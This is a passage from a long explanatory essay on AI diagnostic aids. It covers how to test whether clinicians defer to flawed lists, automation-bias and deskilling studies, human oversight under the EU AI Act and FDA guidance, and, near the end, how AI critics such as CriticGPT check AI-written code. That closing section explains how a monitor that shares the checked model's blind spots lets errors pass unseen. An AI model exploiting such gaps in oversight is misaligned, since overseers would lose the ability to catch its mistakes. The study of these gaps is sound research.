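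Someone then has to find out which diagnoses were wrong. In DDX-BRO, reviewers checked patients whom the main measure had flagged and found a missed diagnostic opportunity in 54% of them, so a list of diagnoses was unlikely to prevent the problems of nearly half of the flagged patients. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* tests a cheaper method on the same 1,204 patients, in which a computer compares each patient's first diagnosis with a later, more definitive one. A second examination by an independent physician, as in Kano, costs more but can reveal findings that the first doctor never recorded, such as a sore calf. A designer could reserve the second examination for a random sample of patients and use the automated comparison for the rest.

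## Testing whether people are judging or deferring

Suppose a clinic gives its GPs a program that lists possible diagnoses, and the share of patients they diagnose correctly rises from 50% to 64%. The GPs may be considering more diseases and choosing well among them, or they may be copying the program, which is right more often than they were. Average accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities, because they differ mainly when the program is wrong, and a good program is wrong too rarely for those cases to change the average much.

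Researchers still often report accuracy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Sixteen reported how often the final decision was correct. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they changed their answer after seeing its advice, but neither measure shows whether the advice was right. Asking people how much they trust the AI doesn't solve the problem, because they may report high trust in a system that simply agrees with them.

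### Three ways to defer

The most obvious kind of deference is adopting the machine's top answer. For example, a GP suspects a clot, sees "infection" at the top of the program's list, and writes that down without asking why it ranked first.

A GP can also defer by choosing only from the list. She may compare its 17 diagnoses carefully and pick the one that fits best without asking whether the patient has something else. Shuffling the list would discourage copying the top answer, but it wouldn't prevent this. Some of the Berlin students whose list lacked the right answer may have deferred this way, despite a warning.

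In the third kind, the GP has got into the habit of opening the list as soon as the patient sits down and thinking afterwards, if at all. You can't detect this from a single diagnosis, because her answers may be perfectly good, but the habit makes the other two kinds more likely. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes researchers who found that both physicians and the public deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before making their own judgment.

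### A test that includes bad lists

To find out whether people defer, a designer has to show them some wrong lists. This would be dangerous with real patients, so the test needs simulated ones.

1. Collect cases with a known diagnosis, and hold back some of the facts so that people have to ask for them. For the man with chest pain, these would include the flight and the sore calf.
2. Prepare three lists for each case. One has the right diagnosis at the top, one has it lower down with a plausible wrong diagnosis at the top, and one omits it. Give different lists to different people, so that the cases with bad lists aren't also the hardest cases.
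3. Have each person ask some questions and record a first answer before seeing the list.
4. Show the list, let the person go on asking questions, and log every question, test and piece of evidence she opens.
5. Record the final answer, and let her type any diagnosis, whether or not it is on the list.
6. Have a comparison group do the same cases with a second look but no list, since people change some answers whenever they think again.

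The log helps show how an answer changed. A GP who changes her answer from infection to embolism after asking about the man's legs has weighed some evidence. If she changes it within five seconds and asks nothing, she probably copied the suggestion, though the word "embolism" may have reminded her of something the man said. Keeping the first answer without checking anything isn't good judgment either.

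The order of the cases matters too, because people who see a few bad lists first will distrust the rest, unlike someone who has used a good program for months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

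Recording a first answer makes everyone form a view before looking, so the test can't detect people who would normally skip that step. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-stage method. A designer can avoid this problem by making the list available from the start in half of the cases, without asking for a first answer. If people do worse with bad lists in those cases than in the others, they probably aren't thinking first when they have the choice.

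### Three measures

The records from the test give three rates:

correction rate = wrong first answers that became right ÷ all wrong first answers

loss rate = right first answers that became wrong ÷ all right first answers

outside rate = final answers that weren't on the list ÷ all final answers when the list omitted the truth

A good tool has a high correction rate and a low loss rate. Everett and colleagues measured something similar by counting how many scores rose and how many fell after physicians read the model's reply.

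When a list omits the truth, an outside rate near zero is a bad sign, because anyone who chooses from the list is certain to be wrong. But a high rate may only mean that people are stubborn, so the designer should also count how many of the outside answers were right, and how many people began with an answer outside the list and then switched to one on it.

The correction rate depends on the program as well as the person, since a list that omits embolism won't help anyone think of it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two narrower measures that allow for this. Both count only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the advice and one of the two is right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with correct advice in which the person switches to it. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person keeps her own answer. The designer can apply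 these measures to a list by treating the top item as the advice.

Both measures leave out cases in which the first answer already matches the advice, though the GP may have been reassured by seeing her own diagnosis on the list.

### Two tools with the same score

Suppose a test has 100 cases. The program ranks the right diagnosis first in 60 of them, ranks it lower in 20 and omits it in 20. One group of GPs sees a ranked list, and another sees an unranked list with evidence for each diagnosis. Before seeing a list, each group gets 50 cases right.

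| Result | Ranked list | Unranked list with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected | 23 of 50 (46%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| Right first answers lost | 9 of 50 (18%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Final answers from outside the list when it omits the truth | 3 of 20 (15%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Right final answers when the truth is at the top | 58 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Right final answers when the truth is lower down | 4 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
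| Right final answers when the list omits the truth | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| All right final answers | 64 of 100 | 64 of 100 |

Both groups gain 14 correct answers. GPs with the ranked list correct more of their mistakes but give up more of their correct answers, and they rarely choose an answer outside the list when they should. GPs with the unranked list miss some good suggestions but cope better with bad ones.

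Which tool is better depends on how good the program is. Suppose it improves and puts the right diagnosis first in 80 cases out of 100, with ten in each of the other groups. If people behave as before, the ranked list gives about 80% accuracy and the unranked one 71%. If the program does worse, with 40 cases in the first group and 30 in each of the others, the figures are 48% and 57%. So deference can raise accuracy if the program is good. But when the program gets worse, for instance because a new kind of patient arrives, the accuracy of GPs who defer falls sharply.

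A designer can redo this arithmetic with the mix of good and bad lists expected in a real clinic, where bad lists will usually be rarer than in the test. The result is only approximate, because people may defer more to a program that is rarely wrong. The test also needs enough bad lists to estimate how often people answer from outside them. If it has only 20, and people answer from outside the list on 3, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

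### How often people follow advice, and when

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definitions of reliance don't separate two mistakes. A person can follow the AI too often or too rarely, or follow it about as often as she should but on the wrong occasions.

Suppose a GP and a program disagree on 100 patients, and the program is right on 70 of them and the GP on the other 30. If the GP could always tell who was right, she would follow the program 70 times and get all 100 right. If she follows it 70 times but picks the occasions at random, she can expect to get 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 right, fewer than the 70 she would get by following it every time. She still follows the program at the ideal rate, so the whole shortfall of 42 comes from failing to tell who is right, which Guo and colleagues call "discrimination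 loss". They call the loss from following the program too often or too rarely "reliance loss".

If a GP can't tell which of the program's advice is bad, always following it is the best she can do, yet by the conventional definition she over-relies on it 30 times. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, instead of one who knows the truth.

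The two mistakes need different remedies. A GP who follows the program too rarely may just need to know how accurate it is. A GP who can't tell its good advice from its bad may need better evidence, or more reason to examine the evidence she has. The community health workers in Kano had the second problem, since they followed helpful and unhelpful recommendations at nearly the same rate.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

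In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested how bad advice from a language model affects doctors' diagnoses. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could use conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

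The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the model's recommendations unaltered and another 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, these errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Three physicians marked the responses without knowing which group each came from. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out a marking scheme much like the one Everett and colleagues used.

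In the preprint, physicians who received only sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their accuracy on the top diagnosis alone was 90.5% and 76.1%. The difference between the average scores understates the effect of flawed advice, because half of the advice in the second group was sound. If physicians in that group also scored 84.9% on their three cases with sound advice, they must have averaged 61.7% on the three with flawed advice, about 23 points lower.

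This is strong evidence that the quality of the advice affected the answers, even among trained physicians who were free to ignore it. It doesn't show how much harm the bad advice did, because every physician had access to advice and the registration doesn't mention recording an answer before seeing it. If these physicians would have scored 72% without AI, sound advice added about 13 points and flawed advice took away about 10. If they would have scored 62%, flawed advice did almost no harm, and the physicians who got it only missed the benefit of sound advice. Some harm seems likely, since American physicians with conventional resources averaged 75% in the trial by Everett and colleagues, but that trial used different cases and doctors.

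We also can't tell from the trial whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group. And the trial tested recommendations, so we can only infer what it means for lists. A physician who reads several possibilities may notice that the first is wrong, or she may copy the first and ignore the rest. The test with three kinds of list would help show which happens.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce the problem. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a colored traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Physicians with these cues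 scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Warning people about particular recommendations is more promising than telling them to be careful in general. But the physicians may have been deferring to the traffic light instead of to ChatGPT. To test this, researchers would need cases in which the light was green but the advice was wrong. Such cases could be common in practice, because other models may detect errors planted by researchers more easily than errors those models would have made themselves.

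### Whether people lose the skill

A doctor who judges well in her first week with a program may not still judge well after a year. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* distinguishes deskilling, in which experienced doctors gradually get worse at unaided reasoning, from never-skilling, in which trainees don't learn it. When a program suggests hypotheses, the skill at risk is thinking of possible diagnoses.

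The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such a program in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

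The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it. That is plausible, but the study is observational. Although the centers belonged to a trial that randomly assigned examinations to days with or without AI, the before-and-after comparison was not randomized.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, so the centers could take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that busier doctors may have been tired or short of time, and questions whether doctors with 27 years of experience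 could lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect how many adenomas they found.

In the second period, doctors with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%, though chance could explain that difference. The doctors may have lost some skill, with the AI only partly making up for it. Or detection may have fallen with or without AI because the new patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time.

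Later studies have not found a loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before AI was introduced, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its rate before AI.

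For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so a moderate loss remains possible. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their improvement could hide a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors might look less carefully while they are in the habit of using AI and recover once they stop.

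But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, is hard to fit with that explanation. Half of the examination rooms at one center had AI, so doctors there also worked with and without it over the same period. The researchers analyzed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years and found no decline in detection without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. This study wasn't randomized either, and three years of extra experience could conceal some loss of skill.

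A stronger design would randomly give AI to some doctors and not others, then switch the AI off and compare the two groups. A large study at the US Veterans Health Administration did the first part. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities that received AI, and fell slightly at 97 that didn't. The study measured doctors' performance with AI available, and its first author, Jason Dominitz, describes deskilling as an open question.

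We can't learn much about diagnosis from these studies, because spotting a growth on a screen depends on visual attention, while thinking of a pulmonary embolism depends on memory. A list of possible diagnoses might strengthen that memory, if a GP who has seen "embolism" beside "chest pain" fifty times starts to think of it herself. Or she might stop trying to remember it because it is always on the list. A designer can find out by saving the possibilities GPs type in before they see a list, and checking whether these include the eventual diagnosis more or less often over time.

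### What to watch in routine use

A clinic can't deliberately use bad lists with real patients, and it often doesn't learn which condition each patient had. But it can look for signs of deference and then investigate them, since most also have explanations other than deference.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| GPs type shorter first answers or leave the field blank | They are busy, or tired of the form | Whether it also happens on quiet days |
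| Final diagnoses hardly ever come from outside the list | The list is very good | Patients whose later diagnosis wasn't on the list |
| GPs adopt the top item without asking or testing anything further | The case was obvious | Whether those diagnoses hold up as often as others |
| GPs agree with the program more than they used to | The program has improved | Whether agreement has also risen in cases where the program was wrong |

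Comparing doctors' notes is a weaker check. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot called PreA. The researchers tested whether a computer could distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from those of physicians who didn't. The computer did little better than chance, which the researchers treat as compelling evidence that physicians weren't adopting the chatbot's text directly. This result does make wholesale copying unlikely. But if the chatbot usually suggests what a physician would have written anyway, her notes will look the same whether she thinks for herself or defers to the chatbot.

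The clinic also needs to know how well its doctors perform without the program. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommends measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling periods of practice with the AI off. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their study as "hypothesis-generating".

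A diagnostic tool can test a GP's unaided judgment by withholding its list of possible diagnoses in a random sample of visits until she has recorded her own. She still sees the list before the patient leaves. If a clinic with 1,000 visits a month does this in one visit out of 20, it collects 50 unaided diagnoses a month, which it then has to check against what the patients turned out to have. By the standard formula for sample size, detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60% between two periods takes about 350 such visits in each. The first period would therefore last seven months, and the clinic has to start it before its GPs get used to the list.

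## When a person using such a tool still oversees it

A GP who diagnoses well on her own may still be unable to correct the program in a particular case. She may know only what its screen shows her, have four minutes left in the appointment, or work in a clinic where disagreeing with the program means filling in a form. Makers and regulators often count on the doctor to catch the program's mistakes, and they call this human oversight.

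### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat oversight as a way to reduce risk and argue that it works only if the overseer meets four conditions. She needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or its effects. She needs epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough to recognize a risk and what would reduce it. She needs self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which people lose when exhausted or too bored to pay attention. And she needs fitting intentions, because she won't oversee the system properly if she doesn't care about doing so.

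In the chest-pain case, the GP must be able to order a scan that the program didn't suggest. She needs some information about the man that the program didn't select for her, and enough skill to notice that its answer doesn't fit. She also needs time and a reason to act on her doubts.

The four conditions are a definition rather than an experimental result. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is sufficient, since a factory robot needs different supervision from a program that ranks university applicants. A designer therefore can't use the conditions to determine when oversight is good enough, but they are a good way to find out where it will fail.

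### Whether a doctor can oversee a list

Hypothesis support seems to give the GP causal power, because she makes the choice and has nothing to overrule. But Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. Suppose the clinic's ordering system accepts a request for a lung scan only when the program puts the chance of embolism at 10% or more. The GP can enter "pulmonary embolism", but the man still won't get his scan. A designer should test for this by entering a diagnosis that isn't on the list and checking that it leads to the same tests and referrals as one that is.

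Knowledge is a harder condition to meet. The GP sees the patient, which gives her an advantage over someone checking the program's output from an office. She can catch a wrong recommendation by seeing that the named disease doesn't fit, but to catch an incomplete list she has to think of the missing disease herself, and she needs the list because she can't always do that. The Berlin students often did think of the right diagnosis when their list lacked it. Still, oversight of a list is weakest for diseases that both the doctor and the program overlook.

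It is harder to stay attentive when a program is reliable. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn to other work when a system rarely fails, and that a long spell without bad consequences can lead to learned carelessness. Choosing among possibilities should keep a GP more alert than approving an answer, but it takes longer, as Benk and Miller found with their word puzzles. A clinic that buys such a tool without lengthening its appointments may leave GPs no time to use it properly.

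The GP's reasons for acting depend largely on her employer. Sterz and colleagues describe a conflict of roles when the person who uses a system to make decisions also has to supervise it. A GP whose clinic judges her by the number of patients she sees has little reason to look for the program's mistakes. If she expects to explain her decisions, she may pay closer attention, but if she has to write an explanation only when she disagrees with the program, agreeing is easier. The clinic could instead ask her to explain a random sample of her decisions, whether or not she agreed with the program. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, adds that people are more likely to have the right intentions if the work is motivating and satisfying.

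### When oversight becomes an excuse

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", though none defined the word.

The first of his two objections is that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Even people who don't follow an algorithm may shift their attention to whatever it highlights. In simulated cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk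 after seeing a risk score. A list could similarly draw a GP's attention to the diseases it names.

The second objection is that promising human oversight makes a flawed system look safe and moves the blame to the person with the least control over it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

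Green's evidence comes mostly from risk scores and facial recognition, and some of it supports human oversight. He notes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. A GP who can examine a leg may be better placed to catch errors than a judge reading a score. But human oversight can serve as an excuse in diagnosis too. The maker of a program that omits the right disease for half of all patients can say that the doctor can always add it.

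Green would improve systems that need constant correction or stop using them. That goes too far for lists, because the Berlin figures suggest that even a list with many omissions can help. It is more reasonable to ask the maker to show that doctors do better with the list than without it, even when cases with bad lists are counted, rather than argue that doctors are free to ignore it.

Green also discusses a contradiction in a Wisconsin court case, *State v. Loomis*. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, but upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. A tool can only improve decisions if it changes some of them. A GP oversees a list when she weighs what it adds, so she can judge independently and still be influenced by it.

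### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has written some of these conditions into law. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output, stop it, and disregard or override its output in any particular situation. The last requirement would be hard to reconcile with the image-sorting tool described earlier, which raised accuracy by making people choose from its list.

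Article 14 requires that the system help its overseers "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias, particularly when the system provides "information or recommendations" for human decisions. The rule therefore also covers hypothesis support, since a list with evidence is information. But being aware of the bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. Flawed advice still seems to have affected the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, and Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify. A provider that took the word "effectively" seriously would test doctors with bad lists and report how often they noticed.

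The article sets a stricter rule for identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, which doesn't apply to diagnosis. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for purposes the Act lists separately, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The second date applies to diagnostic software that needs outside approval as a medical device. Systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. One reason for the delay is that the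 technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one, on quality management, has appeared.

In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe complained in May that the Omnibus had exempted industrial AI but not medical technology. A separate proposal to reform the medical device rules would stop the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The European Parliament is due to vote on that reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organizations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Both groups have a financial interest in the outcome, since stricter testing would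 bring work to the TÜV-Verband's members and looser rules would save MedTech Europe's members money.

### The FDA's guidance on decision support

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check a program can free it from regulation as a medical device. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exclusion. The agency reissued this guidance on January 29, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes it. Software has to meet four criteria:

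1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals such as heart traces.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
3. It supports a health professional's judgment about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

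Green's worry applies to the fourth criterion, because the doctor's supposed oversight is part of the reason for not regulating the tool. The criterion also concerns what the maker intends rather than what doctors do, although the FDA says some developers may need to test usability. A GP can review the basis for each item on a list without learning what the list omits.

The guidance does recognize this kind of error. It divides errors caused by automation bias into commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and omission, in which she fails to act because nothing prompted her. It also recommends that software show relevant unknowns, such as missing input. In the chest-pain case, a line reading "legs: not examined" might help more than a page about how the program works.

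The law firm Snell & Wilmer explains in *FDA Issues Key Updates to CDS Software Guidance* that the FDA used to insist on multiple options, so developers added options even where only one made sense. Under the 2026 revision, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may offer several diagnoses, or a single one when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

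The old rule was a poor way to encourage hypothesis support, because adding implausible diagnoses to a list doesn't widen anyone's thinking. But under the new rule, a program may judge what is improbable from the same incomplete notes that misled the GP. If the notes omit the flight and the sore calf, an embolism looks less likely than it is. Designers still have some legal reason to offer real alternatives. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that the FDA can withdraw its leniency toward a product or a whole category, whereas software that meets all four criteria isn't a device, so it doesn't need that leniency.

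The exclusion doesn't cover urgent decisions, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency hasn't clarified what counts as time-critical, and an article in the National Law Review warns that the term could cover much of health care. A tool for patients with chest pain could fall on either side, because the cause might be an infection that can wait until tomorrow or a clot that may not. The exclusion also doesn't cover software that advises patients. A program like AMIE, which told patients in Boston which diagnoses to discuss with their doctors, would count as a device for that reason alone.

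### If the machine does better alone

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the GP's choice is worth protecting. In several of the trials described earlier, the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, and AI models have improved since. Sterz and colleagues mention other researchers' observation that, ironically, experts end up supervising a system that is supposed to avoid their mistakes.

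Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The doctor corrects a share *r* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Then:

final accuracy = *a* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*) × *r*

She improves on the AI only if *r* ÷ *s* is greater than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*). A doctor who corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils 5% of its right answers would be showing impressive judgment. If the AI is right 80% of the time, she raises accuracy to 86%. If it is right 95% of the time, she lowers accuracy to about 93%. Her break-even point is an AI that is right about 91% of the time. To improve on an AI that is right 99% of the time, she would have to correct errors at more than 99 times the rate at which she spoils right answers. As the AI gets better, its overseer therefore needs more discernment to improve on it but has fewer errors to practice on.

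Accuracy isn't the only argument for letting the machine decide. A program can assess a patient at three in the morning, or in a village with no doctor, and the GP could spend the time this saves on people who need her. If the maker were responsible for the program's decisions, it couldn't blame the doctor for failing to correct them.

One reply is that the doctor knows facts outside the record. This is a good reason to have her collect facts, but not necessarily to let her choose the diagnosis. She could feel the man's calf, type "tender" and let the program make the diagnosis. That would work if the program prompted her to do the right examinations and if she could put everything relevant into words. But a doctor may notice that a man looks much sicker than his temperature suggests and have trouble explaining why.

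Unfamiliar cases are another reason to keep a person in charge. A program may do badly in an epidemic, or in a hospital whose patients differ from those it was trained on. But a doctor helps only if she recognizes the case as unusual and then does better than the program. The American judges were free to treat defendants as individuals, but Green reports that their overrides were typically harmful. Designers shouldn't assume that people will judge well when a program fails.

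Values are a stronger reason, because they matter however accurate the program is. The man may prefer a small risk of a clot to a night in the hospital. A perfect estimate of the risk still doesn't include how much he minds it, and the program has no authority to decide for him, even if he tells it his preferences. This argument therefore supports human control over tests and treatment more than over diagnosis, and the patient's control more than the doctor's.

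People reasonably want someone to be held responsible for a missed clot. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, though they warn against reading this as a legal rule. By their definition, a GP who couldn't have known that the program was wrong wasn't responsible for its mistake, even if she signed the form. Keeping her in charge so that someone is responsible makes sense only if she is able to oversee the program.

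The formula also counts every mistake equally. With the 95% accurate AI, the doctor corrects 25 of its 50 errors in 1,000 patients and changes about 48 right answers to wrong ones. If several of the 25 are clots and most of the 48 are muscle strains that she calls infections, her patients may be better off despite the lower accuracy. A clinic could therefore let her add a dangerous diagnosis or a test freely but require a second opinion before she removes one. It would also have to count unnecessary scans, because too many would undo the benefit.

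Another compromise divides cases between the machine and a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a proposal that does this with conformal prediction, which produces longer lists for harder cases. The machine decides if the list contains one answer, and a person decides if it contains several. In the earlier example, a coverage target of 80% produced a list of infection, embolism and muscle strain for the man with chest pain, so his case would go to the GP. A target of 70% shortens the list to infection alone, so the machine would send him home with an antibiotic. A designer who divides cases this way is therefore deciding which mistakes doctors will have no chance to catch.

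Existing comparisons can't settle the question because most used written cases or images, for which somebody had already collected the facts. A better trial would use real patients and record three decisions for each: the GP's own, the GP's after seeing the program's list, and the program's alone. The program would have to interview the patient itself, because otherwise it would get credit for facts the GP had found. An independent doctor would then examine the patient, and researchers would follow up to learn the true diagnosis.

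If the GP's changes to the program's answer did more harm than good, even for unusual patients and dangerous diseases, that would favor letting the program make the diagnosis. If the program lost its lead once it had to gather the facts itself, or if the GP's corrections prevented serious harm, that would favor leaving the diagnosis to the GP. The answer could easily differ between a rash and chest pain, and it could change with the next model.

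### When the work to check is the AI's own

A reviewer who checks an AI's work faces a similar choice between thinking of possible faults and getting a list of them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find faults in code that ChatGPT had written. OpenAI trains its models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works less well as the answers become too hard for people to judge.

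To train CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They ranked several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned to write the kind they ranked highly. It quotes the suspicious parts of an answer and explains what may be wrong with each, so the reviewer gets a list of possible faults to accept, edit or delete.

The contractors who compared critiques of ChatGPT's own errors preferred the model's critique to a person's in 63% of cases. Model critics also caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each task. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the humans' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

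The critics also invented bugs. Longer critiques caught more real problems but included more false alarms and trivial complaints, much as a longer list of diagnoses includes both more right answers and more wrong ones. McAleese and colleagues had the program write 28 versions of each critique and choose one by a score:

score = predicted quality + length setting × number of passages criticized

A higher length setting favors critiques that raise more problems, so the designer can decide how many false alarms to accept.

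People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own. In this study, then, people mostly removed false alarms, and the critic largely determined which bugs the pair found.

Removing false alarms is useful only if people can recognize them, and the health workers in Kano could barely tell a language model's good comments from its bad ones. Programmers can run code to see whether a bug is real, but a health worker often can't test a comment about a treatment plan before the patient leaves. Ratings from other language models improved physicians' scores in a trial described earlier, but researchers had planted the errors.

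### Faults that the critic shares

A reviewer can at least check a false alarm, but gets no sign of an error the critic missed. The critic is more likely to miss errors if it has the same blind spots as the AI it checks. Suppose an AI produces 100 answers, 20 of them with a serious error, and the critic never raises a false alarm.

| Errors the critic catches | Answers with no fault listed | How many of those are wrong |
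|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84 | 4 (5%) |
| 40% | 92 | 12 (13%) |
| None | 100 | 20 (20%) |

A reviewer sees the same empty list of faults in all three situations. An empty list from the first critic is good evidence that the answer is sound, but one from the last is no evidence. A reviewer who trusts the last critic's list will probably check the answer less carefully than she would have without a critic.

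This problem gets worse if the AI uses the first critic's comments to correct its answers before anyone sees them. It can then fix 16 of the 20 errors, but the four that remain are the ones the critic missed. If the same critic checks the answers again for the reviewer, it will find those errors only if it missed them by chance the first time.

Tests of critics can hide this problem. McAleese and colleagues used bugs that contractors had inserted and natural errors that a person had already noticed. The contractors made the test harder by trying to insert bugs that the critic would sometimes miss, but neither set could include a natural error that people and critics both overlook. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless, so people clearly miss errors that a critic finds, but it is much harder to count the errors that both miss.

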